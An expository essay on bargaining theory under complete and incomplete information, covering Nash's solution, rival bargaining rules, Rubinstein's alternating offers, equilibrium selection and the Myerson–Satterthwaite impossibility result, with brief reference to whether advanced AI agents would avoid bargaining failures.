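# Bargaining under incomplete information: why intelligent agents can still fail to agree

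## What is a bargaining problem, and what would it take to solve one?

A bargaining problem is a situation in which several agreements would benefit every party, the parties rank those agreements differently, and no agreement takes effect unless all accept it. Examples include house sales, wage negotiations, lawsuits that could settle out of court, and treaties between states. Bargaining has been one of the basic problems of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, since the mid-twentieth century. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gave it the form that theorists still start from.

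The parties to a bargaining problem share an interest in reaching a deal but have opposed interests over its terms. This conflict can prevent a deal or delay it. Unions strike and litigants spend years in court, and then they often settle on terms that were available at the outset. In *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) consider explaining such failures a central question of economics. Their explanation is based on incomplete information, which means that at least one party does not know something that matters to the bargain, such as the lowest price the other would accept.

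### The parts of the problem

Nash's own example has no money in it. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, while Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each object has a worth to each man, in points of satisfaction: the pen is worth 10 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, the book 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack, and so on down the list. The feasible agreements are all the swaps the two could make. The disagreement point is what each gets if they make no swap, which here means keeping his own things. Nash counts that as zero, so that every other number measures a gain. A few of the possible swaps, on Nash's figures, come out like this:

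| Bill gives | Jack gives | Bill's gain | Jack's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | pen | 8 | 3 |
| book, whip, bat | pen, toy, knife | 14 | 4 |
| book, whip, ball, bat | pen, toy, knife | 12 | 5 |
| book, whip, ball, bat | pen, toy | 6 | 7 |

Swapping the book for the pen helps both men, but it is inefficient because the swap in the next row gives each of them more. An outcome is efficient (or Pareto efficient) if no change can make one party better off without making another worse off. The last three rows are all efficient. Together with the other efficient swaps, they form the efficient frontier, along which any change that helps one man hurts the other. Bill would prefer the swap that gives him 14 and Jack 4, while Jack would prefer the one that gives him 7 and Bill 6. Nash's rule for choosing among the efficient swaps picks the one that gives Bill 12 and Jack 5.

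Nash took the meaning of the points from the theory of expected utility. If a person can rank any two prospects, including gambles, and does so consistently, then each prospect can be given a number, its utility, such that the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In Nash's example, a man will receive either a Buick or a Cadillac on the toss of a coin. If the Buick has utility 10 for him and the Cadillac 20, the toss has utility 15, and he is indifferent between the toss and any sure thing with utility 15. Maximising expected utility means choosing the action with the highest such average.

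Doubling all of Bill's numbers, or adding a constant to them, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged, so the scale is arbitrary. Nash can therefore put the zero at the disagreement point, and the figures 12 and 5 do not show that Bill gains more than Jack. Gambles also enlarge the set of agreements. If a coin toss decides between the last two rows of the table, Bill can expect 9 and Jack 6, a division that no swap on the list offers on its own.

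The surplus is the total gain from agreement, compared with the disagreement point. Bill's points and Jack's points have no common unit, so their surplus is hard to state as one number. Gains in money are easy to add up, so most of the theory is about sales.

### A seller and a buyer

A seller owns an object that a buyer wants. The seller's cost is the least the seller would accept for it, and the buyer's value is the most the buyer would pay. Each of these reservation prices is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 100, independently of the other, and both parties know this. Only the seller knows the actual cost, and only the buyer knows the actual value. If they do not trade, both gain nothing. Each wants the largest possible gain on average.

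Suppose an item costs the seller 30 and is worth 70 to the buyer. The surplus is 40, and any price between 30 and 70 leaves both better off. At a price of 45, the seller gains 15 and the buyer gains 25. Every price in that range is efficient, because changing the price only moves money between them. The surplus is lost only if they don't trade. If the cost were 60 and the value 50, there would be no surplus, and the parties would be right not to trade. Failure to agree counts as breakdown only if some agreement would have left all parties better off.

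The value exceeds the cost in half of all possible pairs of numbers, and the average surplus in those cases is about 33. However, neither party can tell whether they are in one of those cases. A buyer with a value of 70 knows only that there is a 70 per cent chance that the cost is below 70. If the seller says "I can't go under 65", the buyer can't be sure whether that is true or a bargaining tactic.

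The example goes back to *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983), in which the two parties submit sealed offers. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) then examined what any procedure could achieve between two such parties.

### Types, priors and equilibrium

Nash assumed that bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled, and fully informed about each other's tastes. Without that last assumption, the analysis seems never to end. The buyer's best offer depends on what the buyer believes about the seller's cost, on what the buyer thinks the seller believes about the buyer's value, on what the buyer thinks the seller thinks the buyer believes, and so on.

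Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, found a way round this. He treated each party as if a lottery had drawn it, before the bargaining, from a population of possible parties, which he called types. Each type is defined by its private information, as in "the seller whose cost is 30". Both parties know the odds of the lottery, but each sees only its own draw. This resembles a card game, in which everyone knows the deck but sees only their own hand, and theorists already knew how to analyse card games. A type can include much more than a price. In Harsanyi's main example, two competing firms do not know each other's costs or financial resources, or how much the other has found out about them. Each firm's type therefore includes its costs, its resources and what it knows about the other firm.

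A party's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to the other's possible types before bargaining starts. When all parties hold the same prior, and know that they do, they have a common prior. In the seller–buyer example, the common prior is that all numbers from 0 to 100 are equally likely. Harsanyi called this agreement of beliefs consistency. He treated it as an assumption and acknowledged that it fails in some games. Much of the theory depends on this assumption, but maximising expected utility does not guarantee that it holds.

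A strategy in such a game is a plan for every type a party could be. In the sealed-offer procedure, the seller's plan sets an asking price for every possible cost, whether 0, 30 or 99. The plan has to cover them all because the buyer does not know the seller's actual cost and must reason about every possibility. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one per party, in which every type does as well as it can on average, given its beliefs and the other party's plan. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson describe, each party's offer rises with its own reservation price and also depends on its assessment of the other's. An equilibrium is not guaranteed to be efficient, because it requires only that neither party can gain by changing its own plan alone.

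### Honest reports and voluntary participation

One might try to remove the problem by changing the procedure. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the parties' reports or offers into a trade and a payment. One natural mechanism has the buyer report a value and the seller report a cost to a coordinator in confidence. The coordinator declares a sale whenever the reported value exceeds the reported cost, at the price halfway between. If both were honest, every trade that creates a surplus would happen, and the two would split the surplus evenly.

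The buyer and seller both have reason to misreport. If a seller with a cost of 30 faces an honest buyer and reports 30, the seller gains 12.25 on average over the buyer's possible values. If the seller reports 50 instead, they lose the sale to every buyer with a value between 30 and 50 but get a better price from the rest, and the average gain rises to 16.25. The buyer likewise has reason to report too low a value.

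A mechanism is incentive compatible if no party gains by misreporting, provided that the other reports honestly. In symbols, let *p*(*r*) be the probability that a seller who reports a cost of *r* makes the sale, and *x*(*r*) the payment that this seller can expect, both averaged over the buyer's types. A seller whose true cost is *c* then gains *x*(*r*) − *c*·*p*(*r*) on average. Incentive compatibility for the seller requires

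*x*(*c*) − *c*·*p*(*c*) ≥ *x*(*r*) − *c*·*p*(*r*) for every true cost *c* and every report *r*,

and there is a matching condition for the buyer. The halfway-price mechanism violates it.

A mechanism is individually rational if no party does worse than with no deal, which for the seller means *x*(*c*) − *c*·*p*(*c*) ≥ 0 for every *c*. Myerson and Satterthwaite apply this condition when each party knows its own number but not the other's. It therefore concerns expected gains, and a party may still end up worse off in a particular case. Without the condition, some types would refuse to take part.

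A fixed price can satisfy both conditions, but it misses some deals that would benefit both parties. If the coordinator announces a price of 50 and declares a sale only if both parties are willing, neither can gain by lying or lose by taking part. But a seller with a cost of 60 and a buyer with a value of 90 do not trade. Over all pairs, the fixed price produces a sale in a quarter of cases, while a surplus exists in half. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, without an outside subsidy, no mechanism in this setting is incentive compatible, individually rational and efficient at once.

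### One offer, take it or leave it

The ultimatum game, a much simpler procedure, shows how much the rules and the parties' expectations shape a result. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum, say 100, and a responder accepts or rejects. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If not, both get nothing and the game ends.

A responder who cares only about money should accept 1 rather than get 0. A proposer who expects this will offer 1, but people do not play this way. In a cross-cultural study by Henrich and colleagues, cited in Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, average offers among Western university students usually fell between 42 and 48 per cent of the sum, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. Torges also cites a meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues, which found systematic differences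 between cultures in how responders behave but not in what proposers offer.

If proposers know in advance that a responder turns down anything under 40, that responder will tend to get 40. Torges gives this as a reason why an agent might hold to such a policy, since it makes the agent harder to exploit. But the policy can prevent a deal when proposer and responder come from places with different standards. If the proposer considers 25 a decent offer and the responder considers 40 the minimum, neither gets any of the 100.

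### Two meanings of "solve"

Nash used the word "solution" for both what each party should expect to get and a point that the two might accept as a fair bargain. He had reasons to think these coincide under his assumptions, but in general they can differ. In the ultimatum game between two money-maximisers, the predicted split is 99 and 1, but most people asked to recommend a division would say 50 and 50.

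To predict what rational parties will do, a theorist needs to know what they want, what they believe, and what procedure they follow. If the game has several equilibria, the theorist also needs a reason to think the parties will play the same one. Recommending an agreement requires a standard of fairness or efficiency. When the parties hold private information, a recommendation they can carry out unaided must also be incentive compatible and individually rational, which considerably narrows the options. For example, "trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, at the price halfway between them" is an excellent rule if both numbers are known. But when each party knows only their own number, the buyer has reason to understate the value and the seller has reason to overstate the cost.

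### What intelligence does and does not include

Whether more intelligent parties would avoid these problems depends on what "intelligent" means. Here, greater intelligence means drawing better inferences and choosing better actions from the same information. This follows the usual definition of a rational agent in AI. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, judge rationality by expected success given what the agent has perceived. In their example, a door falls from an aircraft and hits a pedestrian crossing a street. Crossing was still rational, because the pedestrian could not have foreseen the door. Some game theorists use "intelligent" more strongly, for a player who understands the game as well as the theorist who models it. That definition assumes that the player starts with a correct model of everyone's beliefs, which is part of what is in dispute.

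On the narrower definition, intelligence is different from having the other side's information. A buyer with a value of 70 who has seen nothing of the seller can do no better than the 70 per cent estimate, even with perfect reasoning. Once the seller starts to talk, a sharper buyer will learn more, but a sharper seller will give less away.

Intelligence is also different from the ability to bind oneself. Once a responder has been offered 1, the decision is easy, and more intelligence would not improve it. It would have helped to make a commitment before the offer, meaning a binding choice of future behaviour that the proposer could see or verify. People can make commitments through contracts and courts, and to some extent through reputation.

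Intelligent players can still have different expectations. Both players in the failed 25-against-40 exchange may be excellent reasoners, but they learned different standards in different places, and the rules of the game do not determine which standard is right.

The claim to test is that intelligence does not by itself supply any of these three. Torges defends a strong version of this claim for advanced AI systems, arguing that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have guaranteed a peaceful end to the Cuban Missile Crisis, because some obstacles to agreement are largely independent of bargaining skill. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks how expected-utility maximisers could end up with an outcome that all of them like less than another, and reaches a similar list of obstacles: private information that they have reason not to disclose, inability to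 commit, and miscoordination. But Clifton also takes seriously the reply that greater capability may remove some of these obstacles. Artificial general intelligences (AGIs) might let their counterparts inspect copies of them, and so prove both what they know and what they have committed to do. People cannot do that, and how much difference it would make depends on which obstacle is preventing agreement.

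## Why does game theory not pick one agreement even when everything is known?

Parties who hide nothing from each other can still fail to agree if their expectations differ. Suppose that A and B can divide 100 units of some good. Each knows exactly how much the other values every possible share, and that the other is rational. Game theory allows many divisions, and the parties need to arrive at the same one.

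### Naming a share at once

In the Nash demand game, A and B each name a share at the same moment, without talking first. If the shares add up to 100 or less, each party gets the share it named. If they add up to more, both get nothing.

If B demands 40, A's best demand is 60, because asking for less leaves units unclaimed and asking for more leaves A with nothing. B's best reply to a demand of 60 is likewise 40, so the pair is an equilibrium. So are 50 and 50, 99 and 1, and every other pair that adds up to exactly 100. If both demand all 100, both get nothing, but this is also an equilibrium because neither can gain by changing its own demand alone.

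Other equilibria waste part of the surplus. Suppose each party cares only about the number of units it gets, and demands 70 with probability 4/7 and 30 with probability 3/7. A demand of 30 always succeeds. A demand of 70 succeeds only when the other party demands 30, so it also yields 30 on average, and no other demand does better. In this equilibrium the deal fails about a third of the time, and the parties together get only 60 of the 100 units on average.

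Nash called this a "troublesome non-uniqueness" in a 1953 paper that Duman and Trockel examine closely in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* (2020). His remedy was to let demands slightly above the total still succeed with some probability *h*, which falls quickly towards zero as the excess grows. If *a* and *b* are the utilities that the parties demand, A wants to maximise *a*·*h* and B wants to maximise *b*·*h*. Any pair of demands that maximises *a*·*b*·*h* is an equilibrium, because when B's demand is fixed, *b* is a constant, so whatever maximises the whole product also maximises *a*·*h*, and the same goes for B. As the fall in *h* becomes steeper, these equilibria approach the split of the total that maximises *a*·*b*.

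Luce and Raiffa, in their early textbook on game theory, accepted the mathematics of Nash's argument but wrote that "we fail to see why it is relevant". Duman and Trockel object more specifically that Nash's blur treats the two parties alike. If the chance of success falls faster in one party's payoff than in the other's, the same argument leads to a different split, and any efficient split that gives both parties something results from some pair of rates. The symmetry of Nash's answer therefore comes from the symmetry of the blur. *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) has a similar limit. It derives Nash's answer from a new solution concept, assuming that both parties have the same penalty function.

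### Nash's four conditions

Nash's earlier paper took a different route and asked what conditions a reasonable agreement should meet. A bargaining solution is a rule that assigns one agreement to each bargaining problem. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out the conditions as four properties, or axioms, of such a rule:

- Efficiency: the rule always picks an efficient agreement.
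- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: the agreement does not depend on the arbitrary scale of either party's utilities.
- Contraction independence: if some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the choice stands. Nash's followers often call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The only rule that satisfies all four picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. To prove this, Nash took the agreement with the largest product and rescaled the utilities so that it gives each party 1. No available agreement can then give utilities that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that agreement and the chosen one would have a product above 1. The available agreements therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which utilities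 also add up to at most 2. In that larger set, efficiency and symmetry leave only the agreement that gives each party 1. By contraction independence, it must also be the choice in the original set.

Nash defended contraction independence by arguing that two people who would consider an agreement fair when many others are available should be willing to promise in advance to ignore some of the others.

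### One case, several answers

Let A's utility for getting *x* of the 100 units be *x*, and let B's utility for getting the rest be the square root of 100 − *x*. B is averse to risk, so a coin toss for all 100 units is worth the same to B as 25 units for certain, while to A it is worth 50. Kıbrıs uses the same case, on a scale from 0 to 1, to describe a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join.

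Nash's rule maximises *x*·√(100 − *x*), which gives A 66.7 units and B 33.3. B gets less because it is risk-averse, and the rule generally gives risk-averse parties less.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of four axioms that also leads to a unique solution. They replaced contraction independence with individual monotonicity, which requires that a party not end up worse off when new agreements become available and the other party's best possible result stays the same. Nash's rule violates this. Suppose A and B can choose agreements that give them utilities of 100 and 0, 0 and 100, or 75 and 75, or a lottery between these. Nash's rule gives each of them 75. Now add an agreement worth 100 to A and 70 to B. Whatever utility A gets, B can now get at least as much as before, but Nash's rule switches to the new agreement and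 B drops to 70.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the highest utility it could hope for. In the 100-unit case, A's highest utility is 100 and B's is 10, the square root of 100. Each party gets 61.8 per cent of its highest utility when A receives 61.8 units and B receives 38.2.

This rule gives up contraction independence. Suppose a regulation caps A's share at 66.7 units, and neither rule had given A more than that. Nash's answer does not change, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky answer falls from 61.8 to 48.1 because the most A could get is now lower. Whether that makes sense depends on whether an agreement that nobody would have chosen can still support a claim to a larger share. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the choice must stay the same only if the contraction leaves each party's best possible result unchanged.

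The egalitarian rule gives both parties equal gains in utility, and the utilitarian rule maximises the sum of utilities. Both give up scale invariance, and the 100-unit case shows how much that matters:

| Rule | What it chooses | A's units | B's units | Axiom it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | largest product of gains | 66.7 | 33.3 | individual monotonicity |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | equal fractions of each party's best | 61.8 | 38.2 | contraction independence |
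| Egalitarian | equal gains | 9.5 | 90.5 | scale invariance |
| Utilitarian | largest sum | 99.75 | 0.25 | scale invariance, individual monotonicity |

If both utilities run from 0 to 1 instead, the egalitarian rule gives A 61.8 and the utilitarian rule gives A 75, although nobody's preferences have changed. As *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* points out, the parties could therefore manipulate the utilitarian rule by rescaling the utilities they declare. Most people would probably suggest a fifth answer, 50 units each. None of these rules can refer to an equal split of the units, because they use only utilities, and critics have objected to this.

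Suppose A and B play the demand game and each follows a respectable rule. A demands its Nash share of 66.7 and B demands its Kalai–Smorodinsky share of 38.2. The demands add up to 104.9, so the deal fails and both get nothing. Each party has chosen the rule that favours it, but could have done so in good faith. *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (2020) describes a similar clash between two bargainers, Ann and Bob. Bob's argument leads to Nash's solution, while Ann's leads to one by Perles and Maschler, which equalises a measure of what each party concedes. Both solutions are efficient, symmetric and scale invariant.

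### Taking turns

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a more natural bargaining procedure than a single simultaneous demand. A proposes how to divide a total of 1, and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, B makes the next proposal, and they keep alternating until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a share by δ, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for a more patient party.

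Taking turns does not by itself narrow down the outcome. Ray (2006) explains in *Binding Agreements I* that any division is still a Nash equilibrium, because both parties can plan to always propose that division and refuse anything less. But such a plan includes a threat that the party would not want to carry out. If B expects to get 0.5 next round, which is worth 0.5δ now, B should accept slightly less than 0.5 today. Rubinstein therefore required subgame perfection, meaning that each party's plan must be its best choice from every point in the game onwards, including points the plan would never reach.

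Only one division survives. Suppose both parties are equally patient, and let *M* and *m* be the largest and smallest shares that a proposer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer and gets at most *M* one round later, which is worth δ*M* now. The responder will therefore accept anything above δ*M*, so the proposer can always secure 1 − δ*M*:

*m* ≥ 1 − δ*M*.

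A responder who refuses is also sure of at least *m* next round, worth δ*m* now, and will not accept less. The proposer therefore cannot get more than 1 − δ*m* from an immediate deal, and making an offer that the responder will refuse is no better:

*M* ≤ 1 − δ*m*.

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives *m* ≥ 1 − δ + δ²*m*, so *m* ≥ 1/(1 + δ). The second inequality then gives *M* ≤ 1/(1 + δ). Since *m* cannot exceed *M*, both equal 1/(1 + δ). The first proposer gets that share, the responder gets δ/(1 + δ), and they agree at once. With δ = 0.9 the shares are 52.6 and 47.4 per cent, and they approach equality as δ approaches 1.

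The same reasoning applies to the 100-unit case, where B's utility is the square root of the units B receives. If A and B discount their utilities equally, A's opening proposal gives A 100(1 + δ)/(1 + δ + δ²) units. That is 70.1 units when δ = 0.9, and it approaches Nash's answer of 66.7 as δ approaches 1. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) proves a general result that covers this case. It studies two versions of alternating offers, one in which parties settle because they are impatient and one in which they settle because talks might break down. In both, the outcome approaches a Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, but the utilities and disagreement point used in that solution depend on the kind of pressure.

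Connecting axioms to procedures in this way is known as the Nash programme. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, had already derived his solution from axioms and from a model of negotiation, and he later wrote that "each helps to justify and clarify the other". The programme gives a good reason to expect Nash's split when patient parties take turns, but it does not make that split the right one in general, because other procedures lead to different splits. Kıbrıs cites one by Hervé Moulin that leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In a model by Rasmusen, toughness brings a party a bigger share but raises the risk of breakdown. The parties end up with an even split, because whoever has the bigger share has more to lose from being tough. Other theorists have studied populations that play the demand game repeatedly and gradually settle on a custom. *Positive feedback in coordination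 games* (2017) shows that the custom depends on how one models the players' choices, and one model leads to a division that matches none of the standard solutions.

### What the unique answer depends on

Small changes to the procedure can bring back many possible agreements. Rubinstein's proof assumes that the parties can divide the whole as finely as they like. *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit* (van Damme, Selten and Winter, 1989) examines what happens if they must divide money in whole cents. Suppose the sum is $50,000, the interest rate is 10 per cent a year and each round takes a minute. A minute's interest on the entire sum is slightly less than a cent. If A demands one cent more than B was expecting to concede, B loses less by waiting a minute than by giving in, so B can credibly refuse. Every division of the $50,000 is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome,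 and in some equilibria the parties refuse offers for many rounds before they settle.

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, accept this result but doubt that it matters much. Uniqueness fails when people perceive the loss from waiting more finely than they perceive amounts of money, and they think the reverse is usually true. Van Damme and his co-authors also doubted that such tiny amounts influence real bargainers, but they objected that Rubinstein's model relies on one tiny influence and leaves out another that counteracts it.

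Binmore and colleagues also consider the case where each party loses a fixed amount for every round of delay. If A loses less per round than B, A gets everything as first proposer. If they lose the same amount, there are many equilibria, and if each loss is also no more than a third of the whole, some of these equilibria involve delay. This delay can persist even when the time between offers becomes negligible. They therefore question whether rational parties with full information must reach an efficient outcome when bargaining costs are negligible.

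The number of equilibria also depends on when a party can leave for a better option elsewhere. If it can leave after refusing an offer, there is a unique equilibrium. If it can leave after the other party has refused its own offer, there can be several, because it can then present an offer as final. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, found that there can also be several if the parties keep playing some other game while they disagree, as rival firms would. Ray shows that with three or more parties, even the basic procedure need not have a unique equilibrium. If the first party to refuse makes the next proposal, sufficiently patient parties can sustain many different divisions, including wasteful ones. With three parties, a δ above one half is enough.

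Each party must also know how patient the other is. If A proposes first and the two are not equally patient, A's share is (1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_A·δ_B). If δ_A is 0.95 and δ_B is 0.9, A gets 69 per cent. If A believed that δ_B was also 0.95, A would ask for only 51 per cent, so an impatient B has reason to seem patient.

The argument also needs common knowledge of rationality, meaning that both parties are rational, both know this, both know that the other knows it, and so on. They must keep believing this even after unexpected offers. In Rubinstein's equilibrium, a party's expectations do not depend on past offers. Binmore and colleagues point out that if the equilibrium calls for A to offer an even split, but A has always demanded 60 per cent, B must still expect an even split next time. B might reasonably conclude instead that A is stubborn.

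### Focal points and selection theory

People often coordinate without any theory. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asked people where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He called such conspicuous answers focal points. A focal point works because each person expects the other to notice it and to expect the same of them.

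In the demand game, an even split is focal, which is a good reason to demand 50. But a focal point depends on how the parties see the problem. In the 100-unit case, two people who think in units will both notice 50, while two economists who have studied Nash may both notice 66.7. A mixed pair may fail to agree, just as the proposer and responder did when their different customs led them to expect 25 and 40.

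John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten wanted a theory that did not depend on such accidents. Their *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) gives a procedure that selects one equilibrium for every finite game. The procedure uses two main criteria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every party does better in it, and risk-dominates another if, roughly, it is the safer choice for parties who are unsure which of the two the others will play.

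In the demand game, no exact split payoff-dominates another, because whatever one party gains the other loses. Risk dominance can still rank two splits. It multiplies what each party would lose by switching alone to the other split, and favours the split with the larger product of losses. At Nash's split, A would lose 4.9 by switching to 61.8, and B would lose all of its utility, 5.77, by switching to 38.2, because the deal would fail. The product is about 28.1. At the Kalai–Smorodinsky split, A would lose 61.8 and B would lose 0.41, a product of about 25.1, so Nash's split risk-dominates. For any two splits, this test favours the one with the larger product of utilities, so it makes the same choice as Nash's rule.

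*General Social Agents* (2025) applied a slightly modified version of the procedure to 1,500 games, one of which had 10,051 symmetric equilibria, and obtained a single prediction for 1,487 of them. But another reasonable procedure can select a different outcome. Suppose two partners each choose between a joint project, which pays 10 each if both choose it and nothing to a partner who chooses it alone, and a safe option that always pays 7. The 1988 theory gives priority to payoff dominance, so it selects the joint project. Harsanyi's new theory of 1995 relies on risk dominance, so it selects the safe option.

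### Would rational agents all use the same rule?

Rational agents need not all use the same selection rule, even if one rule is correct and they can prove it. Rationality determines how each party should respond to its expectations, but many sets of expectations are consistent with both parties being rational. Suppose that Nash's rule is correct and A can prove it. If A expects B to demand its Kalai–Smorodinsky share of 38.2, A's best demand is still 61.8. The proof is useful to A only as evidence about what B will do. If both parties expect each other to follow Nash's rule, both should follow it, but the same is true of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, an even split, and a rule that gives A three quarters of everything.

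A can safely demand 61.8 whichever of the two rules B follows, while a demand of 66.7 succeeds only if B follows Nash's. A should therefore demand 66.7 only if it is at least 93 per cent sure that B will follow Nash's rule, and B needs about the same confidence that A will follow the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to demand 38.2. With these two rules, bargaining breaks down only if both parties are that confident. If neither is, A demands 61.8, B demands 33.3, and they leave 4.9 units unclaimed. When the rules are further apart, it takes less confidence to cause a breakdown. If A thinks that B will demand either 33.3 or an even 50, A should risk demanding 66.7 once it is 75 per cent sure that B will demand 33.3.

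The reply is more convincing when the problem is symmetric. If B's utility were also equal to its number of units, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules would all give each party 50, and Rubinstein's procedure would come close to that for patient parties. Agents who disagree about the theory could then still agree about the demand. They could also make disagreement less damaging by changing the procedure. Kıbrıs describes a game by Eric van Damme in which each party declares a bargaining rule instead of a number. If the two rules conflict, the procedure removes the agreements that would give either party more than its own rule awarded it, and applies both rules again to what is left. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to declare Nash's. But A and B would first have to agree to play this game. Since it leads to Nash's split, a B who hoped for 38.2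 might prefer another game, and the parties could end up bargaining over the procedure.

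## Why can two perfectly rational parties miss a deal that would help both?

A and B knew everything about each other and could still demand incompatible shares, because rationality alone did not determine which equilibrium they would play. If two parties each have a private reservation price, they will miss some deals that both would have wanted, even when they know which equilibrium they are playing and neither makes a mistake.

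### Two sealed offers

The seller's cost and the buyer's value are again each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. In the game from Chatterjee and Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, the buyer and seller submit sealed offers at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two offers. Otherwise the seller keeps the item and the buyer pays nothing.

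A buyer can do better by bidding a little less than the item is worth to them. Suppose the price is set halfway between the bid and the ask, and a buyer who values the item at 60 bids 59. The price falls by half a unit in every deal that still goes through, and the buyer loses only the deals in which the ask was between 59 and 60, which were worth almost nothing to them. Each further reduction loses deals with a larger gain, so at some point the buyer should stop. The seller has the same reason to ask for more than their cost.

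Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which both offers are straight-line functions of the reservation price:

buyer's bid = ⅔ × value + 8.33

seller's ask = ⅔ × cost + 25

To check the buyer's half, assume that sellers follow their rule. Their asks are then equally likely to be anywhere from 25 to 91.67. A bid of *b* succeeds with probability (*b* − 25)/66.67. The asks that it beats average (25 + *b*)/2, so the price averages (3*b* + 25)/4. A buyer with value *v* therefore expects to gain

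(*v* − (3*b* + 25)/4) × (*b* − 25)/66.67,

which is largest when *b* = ⅔*v* + 8.33. The same calculation from the other side gives the seller's rule.

A buyer with a value of 60 should bid 48.33. This bid succeeds 35 per cent of the time and gains the buyer an average of 17.50 when it does, for an expected gain of 6.13. A bid of 55 succeeds more often, but its expected gain is only 5.63, and that of an honest bid of 60 is 4.59. A seller with a cost of 45 should ask 55 for similar reasons. If these two meet, they do not trade, although any price between 45 and 60 would have left both better off. A seller with a cost of 30 and a buyer with a value of 70 would ask 45 and bid 55, and trade at 50.

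Under these two rules, the bid reaches the ask only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. The parties therefore miss 44 per cent of the deals that would have created a surplus. These are the deals with the smallest surpluses, so the share of value lost is much smaller. On average, the pair realises 14.06 units of surplus out of a possible 16.67, or 84 per cent. A fixed price of 50 realises 75 per cent.

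The more a buyer values the item, the further below that value they bid. A buyer with a value of 100 bids 75, while one with a value of 25 bids the full 25 and never trades. A buyer with a value of 20 can't trade either, because no seller asks for less than 25, even though this buyer and a seller with a cost of 5 would both gain from a sale at 12.

After a failed exchange, each party can work out the other's value or cost from the offer. A bid of 48.33 reveals a value of 60, and an ask of 55 reveals a cost of 45. Both then know that a good deal exists, but the rules require them to walk away from it. Ausubel and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the approach, since real bargainers may be unable to commit to walking away. But if the parties expected a second round, they would have reason to change their first offers, which would then no longer reveal the value and cost in the same way.

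### Other equilibria of the same game

The straight-line equilibrium is only one of many. Suppose every buyer with a value of at least 50 bids 50 and every other buyer bids 0, while every seller with a cost of at most 50 asks 50 and every other seller asks 100. Nobody can gain by changing their own offer, so this is also an equilibrium, and it works like a fixed price of 50. The same approach works at any other price. At a price of 90, the parties realise only 27 per cent of the possible gains, because few buyers have a value that high. In another equilibrium, every buyer bids 0, every seller asks 100, and nobody trades.

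*Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria for this example, one with smooth strategies and one with steps like those above. Their efficiency ranges from the best that any procedure could achieve down to zero. The paper calls this discouraging for practical use, unless people happen to use only straight-line strategies. Subjects in the eight experiments reported in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* did roughly that. The parties face the same problem of choosing among equilibria as in the demand game, but the stakes are higher because they may get stuck in an equilibrium where most deals fail.

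### Why better rules do not remove the loss

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no bargaining procedure, even one with more rounds or a mediator, would let every good deal through, so the problem is not specific to sealed bids. They could cover every procedure at once because of the revelation principle, which says that for any equilibrium of any bargaining game, there is a mechanism in which the parties honestly report their private values to a coordinator and get the same results. The coordinator works out what each party would have done in the original game and carries out the result.

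In the sealed-bid game, for example, the coordinator would shade both parties' offers for them. The sale would go ahead if the reported value exceeded the reported cost by at least 25, at a price of (value + cost + 50)/3. Since the coordinator already shades by the right amount, the parties have no reason to lie. Anything proved about mechanisms with honest reporting therefore holds for all bargaining games.

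The theorem has these conditions:

- The cost and the value are independent, so knowing one's own number gives no clue to the other's.
- Each can be any number in some interval, and the two intervals overlap, so a surplus is possible but not certain.
- Both parties know the probabilities, and both are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain in money.
- Each party knows its own number when it decides whether to take part, and can refuse.
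- The seller receives no more than the buyer pays.

Under these conditions, no incentive-compatible and individually rational mechanism produces a sale exactly when the value exceeds the cost.

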